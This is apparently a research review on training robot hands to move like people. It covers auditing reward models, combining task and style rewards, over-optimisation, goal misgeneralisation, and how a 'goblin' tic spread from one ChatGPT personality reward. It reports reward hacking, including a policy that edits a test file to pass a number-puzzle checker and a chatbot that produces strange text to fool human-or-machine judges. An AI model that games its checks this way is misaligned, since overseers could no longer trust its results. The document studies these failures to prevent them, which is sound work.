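*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses explicit rules to search for surface patterns that predict the label. A language model proposes the patterns without seeing which answers people preferred, and writes each as a line of code that returns yes or no. The software runs every rule on every example, tests whether the result correlates with the label, and repeats the test on held-out data. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, apologetic refusals were almost always the correct choice, so a reward model could do well there by giving high scores to apologies, without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate rules passed the tests. Either that part has no such shortcut, or the rules could not express it.

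Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns, and a trained model does not always use a pattern in its data. They showed this with two older language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Edit tests found that one model relied on nine of ten patterns in the training data and the other on six. Neither relied on a pattern that multiplied the odds of one label by ten. A search of the preference data alone would also miss some leanings, which Christian and colleagues traced to the base model.

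To avoid both errors, some researchers look inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model and reports features for mathematical reasoning and ethical considerations, among others. It is less clear that this approach finds faults nobody suspected. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Riggs and Brinkmann missed some features that affected the reward, and they doubt that searching for features works better than reading the answers that score highly. Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders at first and had less success with them than with edits.

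### The same tests on a moving hand

For a robot hand, an edit might add a slight tremor or bend the little finger further. Changing the joint angles in a recording and scoring it again is quickest, but Ding and colleagues' reward model also receives the motor commands. These would no longer fit the angles, and the mismatch alone might change the score. Changing the commands and rerunning the movement in the simulator gives a physically possible result, but the ball may land somewhere else. It would be sensible to keep only the reruns in which the object follows nearly the same path, and to report how many attempts this excludes.

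Suppose a team adds a tremor to copies of 200 attempts. Raters should watch each original alongside its edited copy without knowing which is which. A control edit could shift the same joints by a similar amount, but smoothly. If the tremor lowers the reward model's score and the smooth shift does not, the model is probably responding to the shaking.

Edits can also test for differences between what the reward model receives and what raters can see. A finger already pressing against a handle hardly moves when its target angle increases, so a rater would not notice the edit. If the score changes a lot, the reward model relies on something that no rater could have judged. The reverse test keeps the finger movements and commands identical but swaps the ball for an egg. The score cannot change, because the reward model has no information about the object, but raters may well disapprove of the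 grip. The share of pairs in which they do would measure how often the reward model misses a problem that raters can see.

Unsuspected properties may be even easier to search for with hands than with text, because a short program can check whether two fingers crossed or whether the thumb stayed straight for more than half a second. A team could run several hundred such checks on the comparisons that Ding and colleagues collected, see which properties correlate with the labellers' choices, and then use edits to find out which of those properties affect the score.

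## Training a policy on the reward without losing the task

Even a reward model that passes all these tests scores only human-likeness. A robot hand also has to catch the ball, so the developer must combine this score with the task reward. The formula for combining them determines what the policy does when the two conflict.

### Three ways to combine the rewards

Let t be the task reward for an attempt and h its human-likeness score. The main options are:

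weighted sum = t + w · h

human-likeness with a KL penalty = h − β log(π/ρ)

product = t · h

The weight w sets how much human-likeness counts. As before, π and ρ are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to the behaviour, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose t is 1 for a catch and 0 for a drop, and h ranges from 0 to 1.

| Attempt | t | h | Sum, w = 0.2 | Sum, w = 2 | h alone, before the penalty | Product |
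|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward catch | 1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Natural catch | 1 | 0.8 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Graceful drop | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

With the small weight, the sum ranks the three attempts sensibly. With a weight of 2, a graceful drop earns more than an awkward catch, as it does when h is the only reward. The product gives any drop zero reward, however graceful.

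The product can still favor a policy that succeeds less often. Its average is the success rate multiplied by the average h of the successful attempts. A policy that catches 90% of balls, but awkwardly (h = 0.2), averages 0.18, while one that catches only half of them, but naturally (h = 0.8), averages 0.40. The sum with the small weight gives the more reliable policy the higher reward, 0.94 against 0.66.

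### The comparison on robot hands

Ding and colleagues used a sum in which human-likeness is weighted by α times a running average of the task reward. In the appendix where they compare formulas, α is 0.2, so human-likeness could add or subtract at most a fifth of the average task reward at each step. If the hand starts to fail and the average falls towards zero, the bonus for looking human shrinks too. This gives the sum some of the product's protection, but only on average, because a single attempt that drops the object in a human-like way still earns the bonus.

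They compared this sum with a reward that combined only human-likeness and a KL penalty, on three tasks that involved handing over or catching objects. The reward without the task term produced higher human-likeness scores, but the task reward stayed very small throughout training. With the sum, both human-likeness and task reward rose. Their explanation is that a reward model for language usually scores the whole answer, including whether it does what the user wanted, whereas theirs scores only how the hand moves.

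The reason the penalty failed to preserve performance on the task is less clear. The team set β to 20, so an action that had become 5% more probable incurred a penalty of about one point, which is the reward model's maximum score for any moment. A penalty this strict should keep the policy close to its starting behaviour, which was good enough for at least two of the three tasks. Larger values of β gave similar results, so the penalty was probably not just too weak. It may have made training unstable. The experiment is a good reason to keep the task reward in the formula, but weak evidence that a KL penalty cannot preserve a skill.

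The size of the weight also mattered, though less than the choice of formula. A small α with the running average usually gave higher success than a fixed weight, and human-likeness scores stayed fairly high.

### When a higher score stops meaning better behaviour

Even with a sensible formula, training can go on too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised language models against a small reward model, and used the large one to measure the true quality of the results.

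The true score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the true score well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model:

best-of-n: true gain = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d(a − b · log d)

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. By the first formula, its true gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance. By the second, the true gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The peak was higher with larger reward models. The team found the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

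Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then half of any gain in the score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never drops. Quality can fall only if the errors favour the behaviour that training moves towards. The spinning robot arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments is an example, because it moved faster than any arm in the training data.

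Gao and colleagues also tested the usual remedy, a KL penalty. At any given distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to where it started, much as stopping early would, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

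### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which an imperfect score can lead to improvement followed by decline, but also to steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement. A few good early checks therefore don't show where the peak will be, or whether there is one.

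The most useful addition concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true gain in a simplified model:

true gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. The problem resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each extra draw helps less than the one before. If p were 1, 4,000 comparisons would support a gain of up to 4.2σ, and divergence beyond about 9 would add no further gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum gain by only 12%.

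The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted growth explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The practical advice is to set the limit on divergence according to the amount of preference data, so a team with few comparisons should stop earlier. However, the proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all the others, so comparisons give no information about answers that nobody compared. Reward models are useful because they generalise to some of those answers. The formula therefore accurately describes how the gain grew in these experiments, but it doesn't show how much a reward model can achieve on unfamiliar behaviour.

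Retraining the reward model on new feedback also slowed over-optimisation in work by Wolf and colleagues, cited in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), though each round helped less than the one before. Ding and colleagues did this for their training tasks but not for their four new tasks, so any over-optimisation in their study probably happened on the new tasks. Labellers judged only the final policies on the new tasks, so it's unknown whether earlier versions would have looked more human.

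### A classifier that trains alongside the policy

A fixed reward model keeps its faults, and the policy has the whole of training to find them. Another approach is to retrain the source of the reward continually. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, do this with a method called VARL, which works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. An automatic checker gives each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
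3. A classifier estimates the probability that an answer came from a set of human examples and not from the policy.
4. The policy trains on the product of the two numbers.
5. The classifier trains on human examples and on the policy's latest passing answers, and the cycle repeats.

An ideal classifier would give an answer with a certain feature the score

D = share of human examples with the feature / (that share + share of policy outputs with the feature)

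In one experiment, about 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of the stories from a policy trained on a judge's verdicts alone. If the classifier used only tone, it would give an ominous story from that policy at most a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 probability of being human, and any other story at least 0.64. So the reward for a trick falls as the policy overuses it, which does not happen with a fixed reward model.

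In bug fixing, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits were close in size to human repairs. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the policy tended to rewrite the program from scratch despite instructions not to. In story writing, a language model was the checker, and a stronger one did the final judging. VARL raised the share of wins against human stories from 2% to 22%. Stories from ordinary training won slightly more often but were much less varied. Both win rates were far below the 50% that would mean parity with human writers.

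The third task was a number puzzle with a checker that the policy could defeat by editing the test file. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated in only 1% of its answers. With ordinary training, the policy stopped doing the arithmetic and cheated more than 96% of the time. A KL penalty didn't prevent this at either strength tested. The penalty adds up changes in the probability of each word, so it can be small for a cheating answer that reuses most of the words in an honest one. Both penalties were weak, at 0.01 or less, so a stronger one might have reduced the cheating but also lowered accuracy.

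Multiplying the two rewards worked much better here than adding them. With the sum, a cheating answer still got its full point from the checker. In bug fixing, the two methods performed about equally well.

The examples for the puzzle came from another language model, o4-mini, which cheated in a tenth of them. If the policy always cheated, an ideal classifier would give cheating answers a score of only 0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.09, so a few bad examples do little harm. If o4-mini had cheated in most of the examples, the classifier would have rewarded cheating.

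The team measured human-likeness by comparing the size of edits and by using a language model to label 15 features of each story, such as genre and pacing. They did not test whether people would find the outputs more human. VARL also lacks the main attraction of Ding and colleagues' reward model, which is that it can be reused on new tasks. VARL needed 22,000 human bug fixes and 25,000 human stories, and a new task would need its own examples. Successful training also doesn't produce a standard that could be applied to other tasks, because the ideal classifier gives everything a score of 0.5 when the policy matches the examples perfectly.

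### When the judge is easy to fool

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot, using leading language models of the time as fixed judges of whether each reply came from a person or a machine. The reward kept rising while the chatbot wrote increasingly strange text that the judges mistook for human writing. The team collected these texts as hard cases and trained two judges of their own, one that saw only the reply and one that also saw the conversation.

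| Judge | Accuracy on the ordinary test set | Accuracy on the hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 32% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 91% | 91% |
| Trained judge, with the conversation | 89% | 31% |

The judge that saw only the reply had the better test results, but when the team trained the chatbot with it, the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding replies that made no sense in the conversation. Only the judge with the worse test results was usable. The hard cases came from policies that had exploited earlier judges, and they did not cover the weakness that the new policy exploited.

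Ding and colleagues' reward model gets no information about the object, so it resembles the judge that saw only the reply. They add a task reward to it, but this discourages natural but senseless movements only when those movements also make the hand less successful at the task. For example, the policy might hold a full cup at a slant without penalty if the task reward depends only on where the cup ends up.

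### Adding the classifier to other rewards

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025), a policy plays chords to a live melody without knowing what comes next. When rewarded only for harmony, the policy repeats a few safe chords. The team added a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. The total reward is an equally weighted sum of the harmony reward, the classifier's reward, and penalties for breaking simple musical rules.

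On test melodies, the classifier raised diversity from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the original songs. Harmony, the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, rose slightly from 0.476 to 0.497. The pattern was the same on a collection of songs that the policy had not trained on. The classifier was given only the chords, not the melody, so that its standard would carry over to new melodies. Ding and colleagues left out the object for the same reason, but here the harmony reward checks whether the chords fit the melody.

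Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it significantly higher than an earlier one for speed of adaptation and for their own sense of control. The earlier system also differed in its training data and one other training term, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of the classifier.

The results were sensitive to the balance between the three parts. Doubling the classifier's weight reduced harmony to 0.456 without improving diversity. When the team removed the rules, the policy produced invalid chord sequences that still scored well, so simple hand-written checks are still needed alongside a classifier.

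### Making human movement a constraint

Human-likeness can also come from limiting what the policy can do, rather than from a reward. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and trains the policy only on the task reward. Its method, MAQ, cuts recordings of people into short overlapping segments, nine actions long in the main tests, and learns a limited set of typical segments. The policy picks one entry from this set based on the current situation. A decoder turns that entry into nine actions suited to the situation, and the hand carries them out before the policy picks again.

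The tests of MAQ used four simulated tasks with a Shadow Hand and 25 recordings per task. With RLPD, the strongest of three training algorithms, MAQ raised similarity to human movement from 0.10 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is as similar as human recordings are to one another. Average success fell from 0.68 to 0.52, mostly because success at hammering a nail fell from 1.00 to 0.56. With the two weaker algorithms, average success rose, probably because segments of human movement gave them a better starting point.

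Nineteen people watched pairs of videos, one showing a person's demonstration and the other a trained policy, and chose the one they thought was human. They wrongly chose the MAQ policy in 39% of trials, compared with 24% for RLPD without MAQ. If nobody could tell the difference, the figure would be 50%. Each percentage comes from about 76 trials, so the gap between these two policies is only slightly larger than chance could plausibly produce, but MAQ also improved the result for the other two algorithms.

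A MAQ policy cannot over-optimise a human-likeness score because it isn't trained on one. It could still combine human segments in an order that no person would use, or reach situations so unlike the recordings that the decoder's output stops looking human. It also commits to nine actions at a time, so it may react too slowly if the object slips.

### Which method suits which task

The scaled sum with an existing reward model is the natural choice for a new task that has no human examples. It also works when the policy rarely succeeds. The hands never succeeded in Ding and colleagues' two-object throwing task, so multiplying the reward model's score by success would always have given zero, and the policy would have had nothing to learn from.

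The product suits tasks with a clear pass or fail, a starting policy that already passes sometimes, and plenty of human examples for the classifier. It helps most when the checker has loopholes that people would not use. If the task reward varies by degree, as with harmony, a sum that includes the classifier may be enough, but somebody has to tune the weights.

Training on the human-likeness reward alone, with a KL penalty, makes sense only if the raters' judgements already cover whether the behaviour completes the task. MAQ suits a team that has recordings of the task and would accept a lower success rate in exchange for movement that stays close to those recordings.

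### Signs of trouble during training

The developer should plot each part of the reward separately, because a rising total can hide a falling task reward. In Ding and colleagues' failed comparison, the human-likeness score alone would have looked like success.

The surest way to check the reward model's score is to have raters periodically compare the current policy with an earlier version. By the sign test, if raters preferred the current policy in 60 of 100 comparisons where they stated a preference, that would be just enough to suggest a real preference. If half of all answers are "not sure", collecting those 100 takes one person between half an hour and a little over an hour at the robot-hand labellers' pace. If the score has risen since the last check but people no longer prefer the newer policy, training has probably continued past the point where it helps, and the developer can go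 back to a saved earlier version.

Loss of variety often shows up sooner and is easy to measure. The music policy repeated its chords, and the story policy kept using the same ominous tone. For a robot hand, a developer could track how often each finger posture occurs and look for one that becomes much more common than at the start of training.

The KL divergence from the starting policy is a poor way to detect when a policy is exploiting the reward. Damani and colleagues found that answers that cheated could stay close to the starting policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from it than best-of-n did for the same improvement.

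A classifier trained alongside the policy needs its own checks. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs whole stories instead of summaries, it relied on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. If the classifier is nearly always right, almost everything the policy does gets a reward close to zero. Damani and colleagues therefore paused the classifier's training whenever its accuracy reached 80%. Wu and colleagues similarly held off training theirs until the policy was getting enough reward from it.

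Brief failures are normal with this kind of training. In the number puzzle, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell almost to zero, probably because the classifier had learned to recognise it. A fixed reward model can't adapt in this way, so the same rise would be a reason to stop training.

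## Testing the trained policy on new objects and new goals

All these checks use the tasks the policy is being trained on, so they can't show whether human-likeness carries over. A team can test that in two ways. It can freeze the policy and give it a new object or goal, or it can keep only the reward model and use it to train a policy on the new task, as Ding and colleagues did for their four unseen hand tasks. A frozen policy can fail in ways that training on the new task would often correct, so one test's result can't replace the other's.

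### A capable policy with the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, which was worth 10, so the reward was correct. When the team moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to run right.

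This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach. A correct reward can't prevent this by itself, because it influences the policy only through the situations that come up in training. On every training level, running right and getting the coin earned the same points, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

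In the grid worlds of Chen and colleagues, some reward models favoured calm water over reaching the goal, so the learned reward itself was wrong. On video, a policy that follows a wrong reward can look the same as one that has learned the wrong goal under a correct reward. The reward model gives the bad behaviour a high score in the first case and a low score in the second.

Success rates can hide the problem. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59% of levels, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. A test with a new goal therefore needs a baseline that ignores the goal. For a robot hand that has to put a cube in a new spot, the baseline could be a policy that always aims for the old spot.

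*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following that partner, even though it could observe its negative rewards, and did worse than it would have by moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill.

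Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the policy is still capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training would let it do the task well. If a robot hand fails on a new goal, a robotics team can check for this capability by training the hand briefly on that goal and comparing its progress with training from scratch. If the hand recovers quickly, it already had the skill.

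More varied training often helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures in CoinRun. But it is hard to know in advance which properties to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead found that shape tended to matter more than colour in 108 agents trained on coloured shapes.

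Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second object lacked. This could matter for robot hands, since tuning for human-likeness usually starts from a policy that already learned the task another way. The experiments used small mazes, so they justify checking a tuned hand for habits left over from earlier training but don't show that it has any.

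### What to change

A new task can differ from the old ones in its object, its goal or the robot's body. Changing one at a time shows which change causes a failure, but some failures appear only when two things change together.

| Change | Example | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Placing an egg instead of a ball | The grip looks natural but is too tight |
| Goal | Throwing the ball instead of placing it | The fingers stay curled when they should release |
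| Body | Placing the ball with longer fingers | Familiar joint angles put the fingertips in the wrong place |
| Object and goal | Throwing and catching an egg | The hand does not give way as the egg lands |

A hand could pass the tests with the placed egg and the thrown ball and still break every egg it catches.

Ding and colleagues' reward model can score a hand with longer fingers or weaker motors, but not one with a different set of joints. Someone would first have to translate a three-fingered hand's postures into those of the Shadow Hand. A reward that works from video avoids this problem. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, learned such a reward from videos of one robot body and report that it successfully trained a different one. But a simulated rater supplied the preferences, and real people might judge the same movement differently on another body.

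The test should also include tasks where the human way of moving is wrong for a robot, because without them human-likeness will look better than it is. People open a jar with several short twists because their wrists only turn so far, but a robot whose wrist turns all the way round could do it in one continuous twist. People shift their fingers on a hot dish because it hurts, but a metal hand that did so would only risk dropping it. The team should write down these tasks, and the movement it hopes to see, before it looks at any results. A good policy would move less like a person on these tasks and succeed just as often. If it still twists and regrips the jar, the extra time shows how much the habit slows it down.

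### Fair comparisons

Each task needs three policies: the original, a copy trained further on the task reward alone, and a copy trained further for the same length of time with the reward model added. The comparison between the two copies, which Ding and colleagues' study lacked, matters most because it separates the effect of the reward model from that of extra training.

Starting both copies from the same saved policy also makes differences in success easier to detect. On Ding and colleagues' new tasks, success rates had a standard deviation of about 0.36 over ten runs. With ten unrelated runs on each side, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 2.8 × 0.36 × √(2/10) = 0.45, or 45 percentage points. A fall in success from 70% to 40% would probably go undetected. Recording more attempts by the same ten policies would hardly help, because most of the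 variation is between training runs. Comparing each tuned policy with the other copy from the same saved policy removes whatever variation the two share.

The raters should be people who did not label any of the training data, and they should not know which policy they are watching. Robotics teams already have good procedures for blind testing. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, tested every policy in random order from one starting position before moving to the next, and the operator did not know which policy was running. Changes in lighting, wear or the operator's attention therefore affected all the policies about equally. The study recorded both success and partial progress for each attempt.

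*RobotArena ∞* (2025) shows raters two videos that start from the same situation, lets them declare a tie and asks them to explain their choice in writing. It found that asking for a reason made the labels more accurate. In a study of human-likeness, the reasons would also reveal which raters only chose the hand that succeeded.

*RoboArena* (2025) lets evaluators at many institutions choose their own tasks and scenes for blind comparisons. This covers far more situations than one laboratory could, but makes it harder to tell whether the object or the goal caused a failure.

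The team should measure success with the simulator or a fixed checklist and report it beside human-likeness for every task. The best tasks are those the original policy completes perhaps 30% to 70% of the time, so that the success rate has room to rise or fall.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose that people who state a preference really do choose the tuned policy 60% of the time. The number of decided trials needed to detect this is

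n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

where p is 0.6. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference, which statisticians call 80% power. The result is 194. If 62% of answers are "not sure", as on Ding and colleagues' new tasks, only 38% of trials count, and the team needs about 510.

| True preference | Decided trials needed | All trials, if 62% are "not sure" |
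|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 782 | about 2,060 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 | about 510 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 | about 120 |

Ding and colleagues had 189 decided trials across their four new tasks, about enough to detect a 60 to 40 preference overall. Each task had only about 47, enough to detect a 70 to 30 preference, so the study could easily have missed a smaller improvement or deterioration on any one task.

Testing every combination of a new object, goal and body gives seven new conditions, or about 3,600 trials. At 10 to 20 seconds per trial, rating them would take 10 to 20 hours for each control policy. Split among twenty raters, that is an hour or less each.

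The formula assumes that trials are independent. If 194 trials come from only ten tuned policies, and results for the same policy have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 68 independent trials. With 40 policies, the same 194 trials would be equivalent to about 140 independent trials. It is therefore better to train more policies and recruit more raters than to repeat trials with the same few.

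Comparing more policies also requires more trials. The usual practice is to divide the permitted risk of a false alarm among all the pairs. Ranking three policies involves three pairs, so each pair needs about 260 decided trials instead of 194. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, saves trials by choosing which policy to run next based on which pairs are still unclear. A team that only wants to claim that the tuned policy beats both controls doesn't need to split the risk, because that claim requires both tests to succeed.

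Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as they look significant produces far more than 5% false alarms. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a valid way to stop early. The team fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, then uses a rule after each trial to decide whether to continue, declare a difference or stop without declaring one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends early stopping to graded measures of progress, which suit robot hands well because a hand that catches a ball and then fumbles it has done better than one that misses.

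### What reusable robot rewards measure

Nobody seems to have run a test like this for human-likeness. The best recent evidence on reusing rewards comes from models that score a robot's progress on its task.

*Robometer* scores a video against a written instruction. Its developers trained it on more than a million recordings of 21 robot bodies, then tested it on 976 recordings from three institutions that were not in its training data. These covered six bodies, including human hands, and three of the bodies were new to the model. The main test was to rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The rankings were scored with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. *Robometer* reached 0.64 (0.66 elsewhere in the paper), compared with 0.50 for the best existing alternative. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean 82% of pairs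 were in the right order.

A version of the reward model trained only to estimate progress in successful recordings scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Yet all three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on a common test of whether the model's score rises steadily during a successful video, which a model can pass by tracking the passage of time. A test of human-likeness should be as demanding as the one that separated the three versions, and should include awkward successes and graceful failures.

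*Robometer* also worked as a reward for training. On a real robot arm, it raised a policy's success on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while the rival reward reached 55%. Each was tested in 20 trials, so the gap is 17 successes against 11, which chance could plausibly explain. On a two-stage task, *Robometer* reached 70% and the rival 20%, a much clearer difference.

*Robometer* generated its comparisons automatically, ranking successes above failures, the requested task above a different one, and normal videos above partly reversed ones. Nobody had to judge style, so a jerky success should outrank a graceful failure. That is right for a task reward, but it means the results are not evidence that human-likeness transfers. They do make it more plausible that a single reward model can cover many objects and bodies if its training data are varied enough. *Robometer* also has no direct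 information about contact forces or how secure a grip is.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and translates the new situation instead. The paper distinguishes two ways a reward can fail on new objects. The reward may have learned the wrong rule, such as "avoid laptops" when the person wanted to keep liquids away from electronics. Or it may have learned the right rule but give arbitrary scores to objects that were not in its training data.

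Their method works in three steps:

1. A language model compares a person's demonstrations with other ways of doing the task and infers the intent, for example "pack art supplies".
2. For each new object, it decides whether the object is relevant to that intent. Modelling clay is relevant, so it counts as the paintbrush from training. A toothbrush is not, so it counts as a distraction.
3. The old reward scores the translated scene.

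Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with a pool of more than 50 objects, measuring how often the reward favoured the movement the person would prefer. The method improved on the next-best way of matching objects by 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones. The preferences came from a known rule, and the method received clean written descriptions of the objects, which a robot in a kitchen would not have.

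This approach wouldn't help Ding and colleagues' reward model, because its input doesn't include the object. For a reward model that does receive the object, the choice of intent would be critical. An egg and a ball are equivalent if the intent is to move round things, but not if it is to hold things as firmly as possible without damaging them.

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller range of tests. A progress reward should keep its meaning across new tasks, objects, camera angles and robot bodies. The survey describes imperfect attempts as the most demanding case, because real robots stall, undo their own work and try again. Another test pairs a video with the wrong instruction, which should lower the score.

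Most of these tests would work for human-likeness with small changes. For the wrong-instruction test, a team could take one recording of fingers opening and describe it first as the end of a throw, then as part of carrying a cup. Raters would presumably approve of the motion only when it was described as a throw, but Ding and colleagues' reward model would have to give it the same score both times.

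Zhang and colleagues also warn against judging a reward only by the policy it produces, because exploration, the policy's design and the way the task resets all affect the result. A team that reuses a human-likeness reward on a new task should therefore report both the tuned policy's results and how well the reward model agrees with raters on that task.

### Human-like partners in training

Some new goals involve another person, such as handing over a cup, and robots usually practise these with a simulated partner. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most human-like partner is the best one to train with, using eight models of human drivers and six models of people handing over an object. They measured how closely each model matched recordings of real people, trained robot policies with each one, and tested every policy with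 separately fitted versions of all the models.

No measure of human-likeness was a reliable guide to the best training partner. One measure averaged the mismatch with real people over several features, such as speed and acceleration. In the handover task, the model closest to people by this measure produced the worst policy of the six. In driving, the model closest to people by the same kind of average was the best partner, although it had a crash rate of 63%. Another measure, Fréchet distance, compares the overall statistics of two sets of movements. The model closest to people by Fréchet distance was the worst handover partner in every version of the test.

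Even training with the same kind of partner used in the final test did not always give the best results. Policies trained with one realistic driver model, which almost never crashed, earned an average reward of 26.9 when they met a separately fitted version of it. Policies trained with five of the other models did better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners may teach a policy to cope with more situations. But difficulty alone is not enough, since training with two models that accelerated and steered at random produced poor policies.

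These results concern the simulated person's behaviour, so they are not evidence against giving the robot hand a human-like style. The final tests also used simulated partners, and in the handover task both hands were only moving points. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose a training partner solely for its resemblance to people. A team that wants a robot hand to pass cups should train it with several partners, including some clumsy ones, and compare the resulting policies in handovers with real people.

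## Finding habits that spread to situations where they were never rewarded

Tests on new tasks measure traits the team already has in mind. Training can also give a policy a habit nobody intended, and the habit can appear where no reward model was scoring the behaviour. The best evidence comes from language models, because a single policy answers every kind of prompt. Ding and colleagues trained a separate policy for each hand task, so a habit learned from throwing couldn't pass directly into the policy that opens bottles, but it could if one policy did both.

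### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

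Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time the team found them concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions partly explain this gap, since playful writing contains more odd metaphors. But mentions had been growing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure doesn't show how often the words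 raised the score within a dataset, or by how much.

OpenAI tracked mentions during training both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The Nerdy reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

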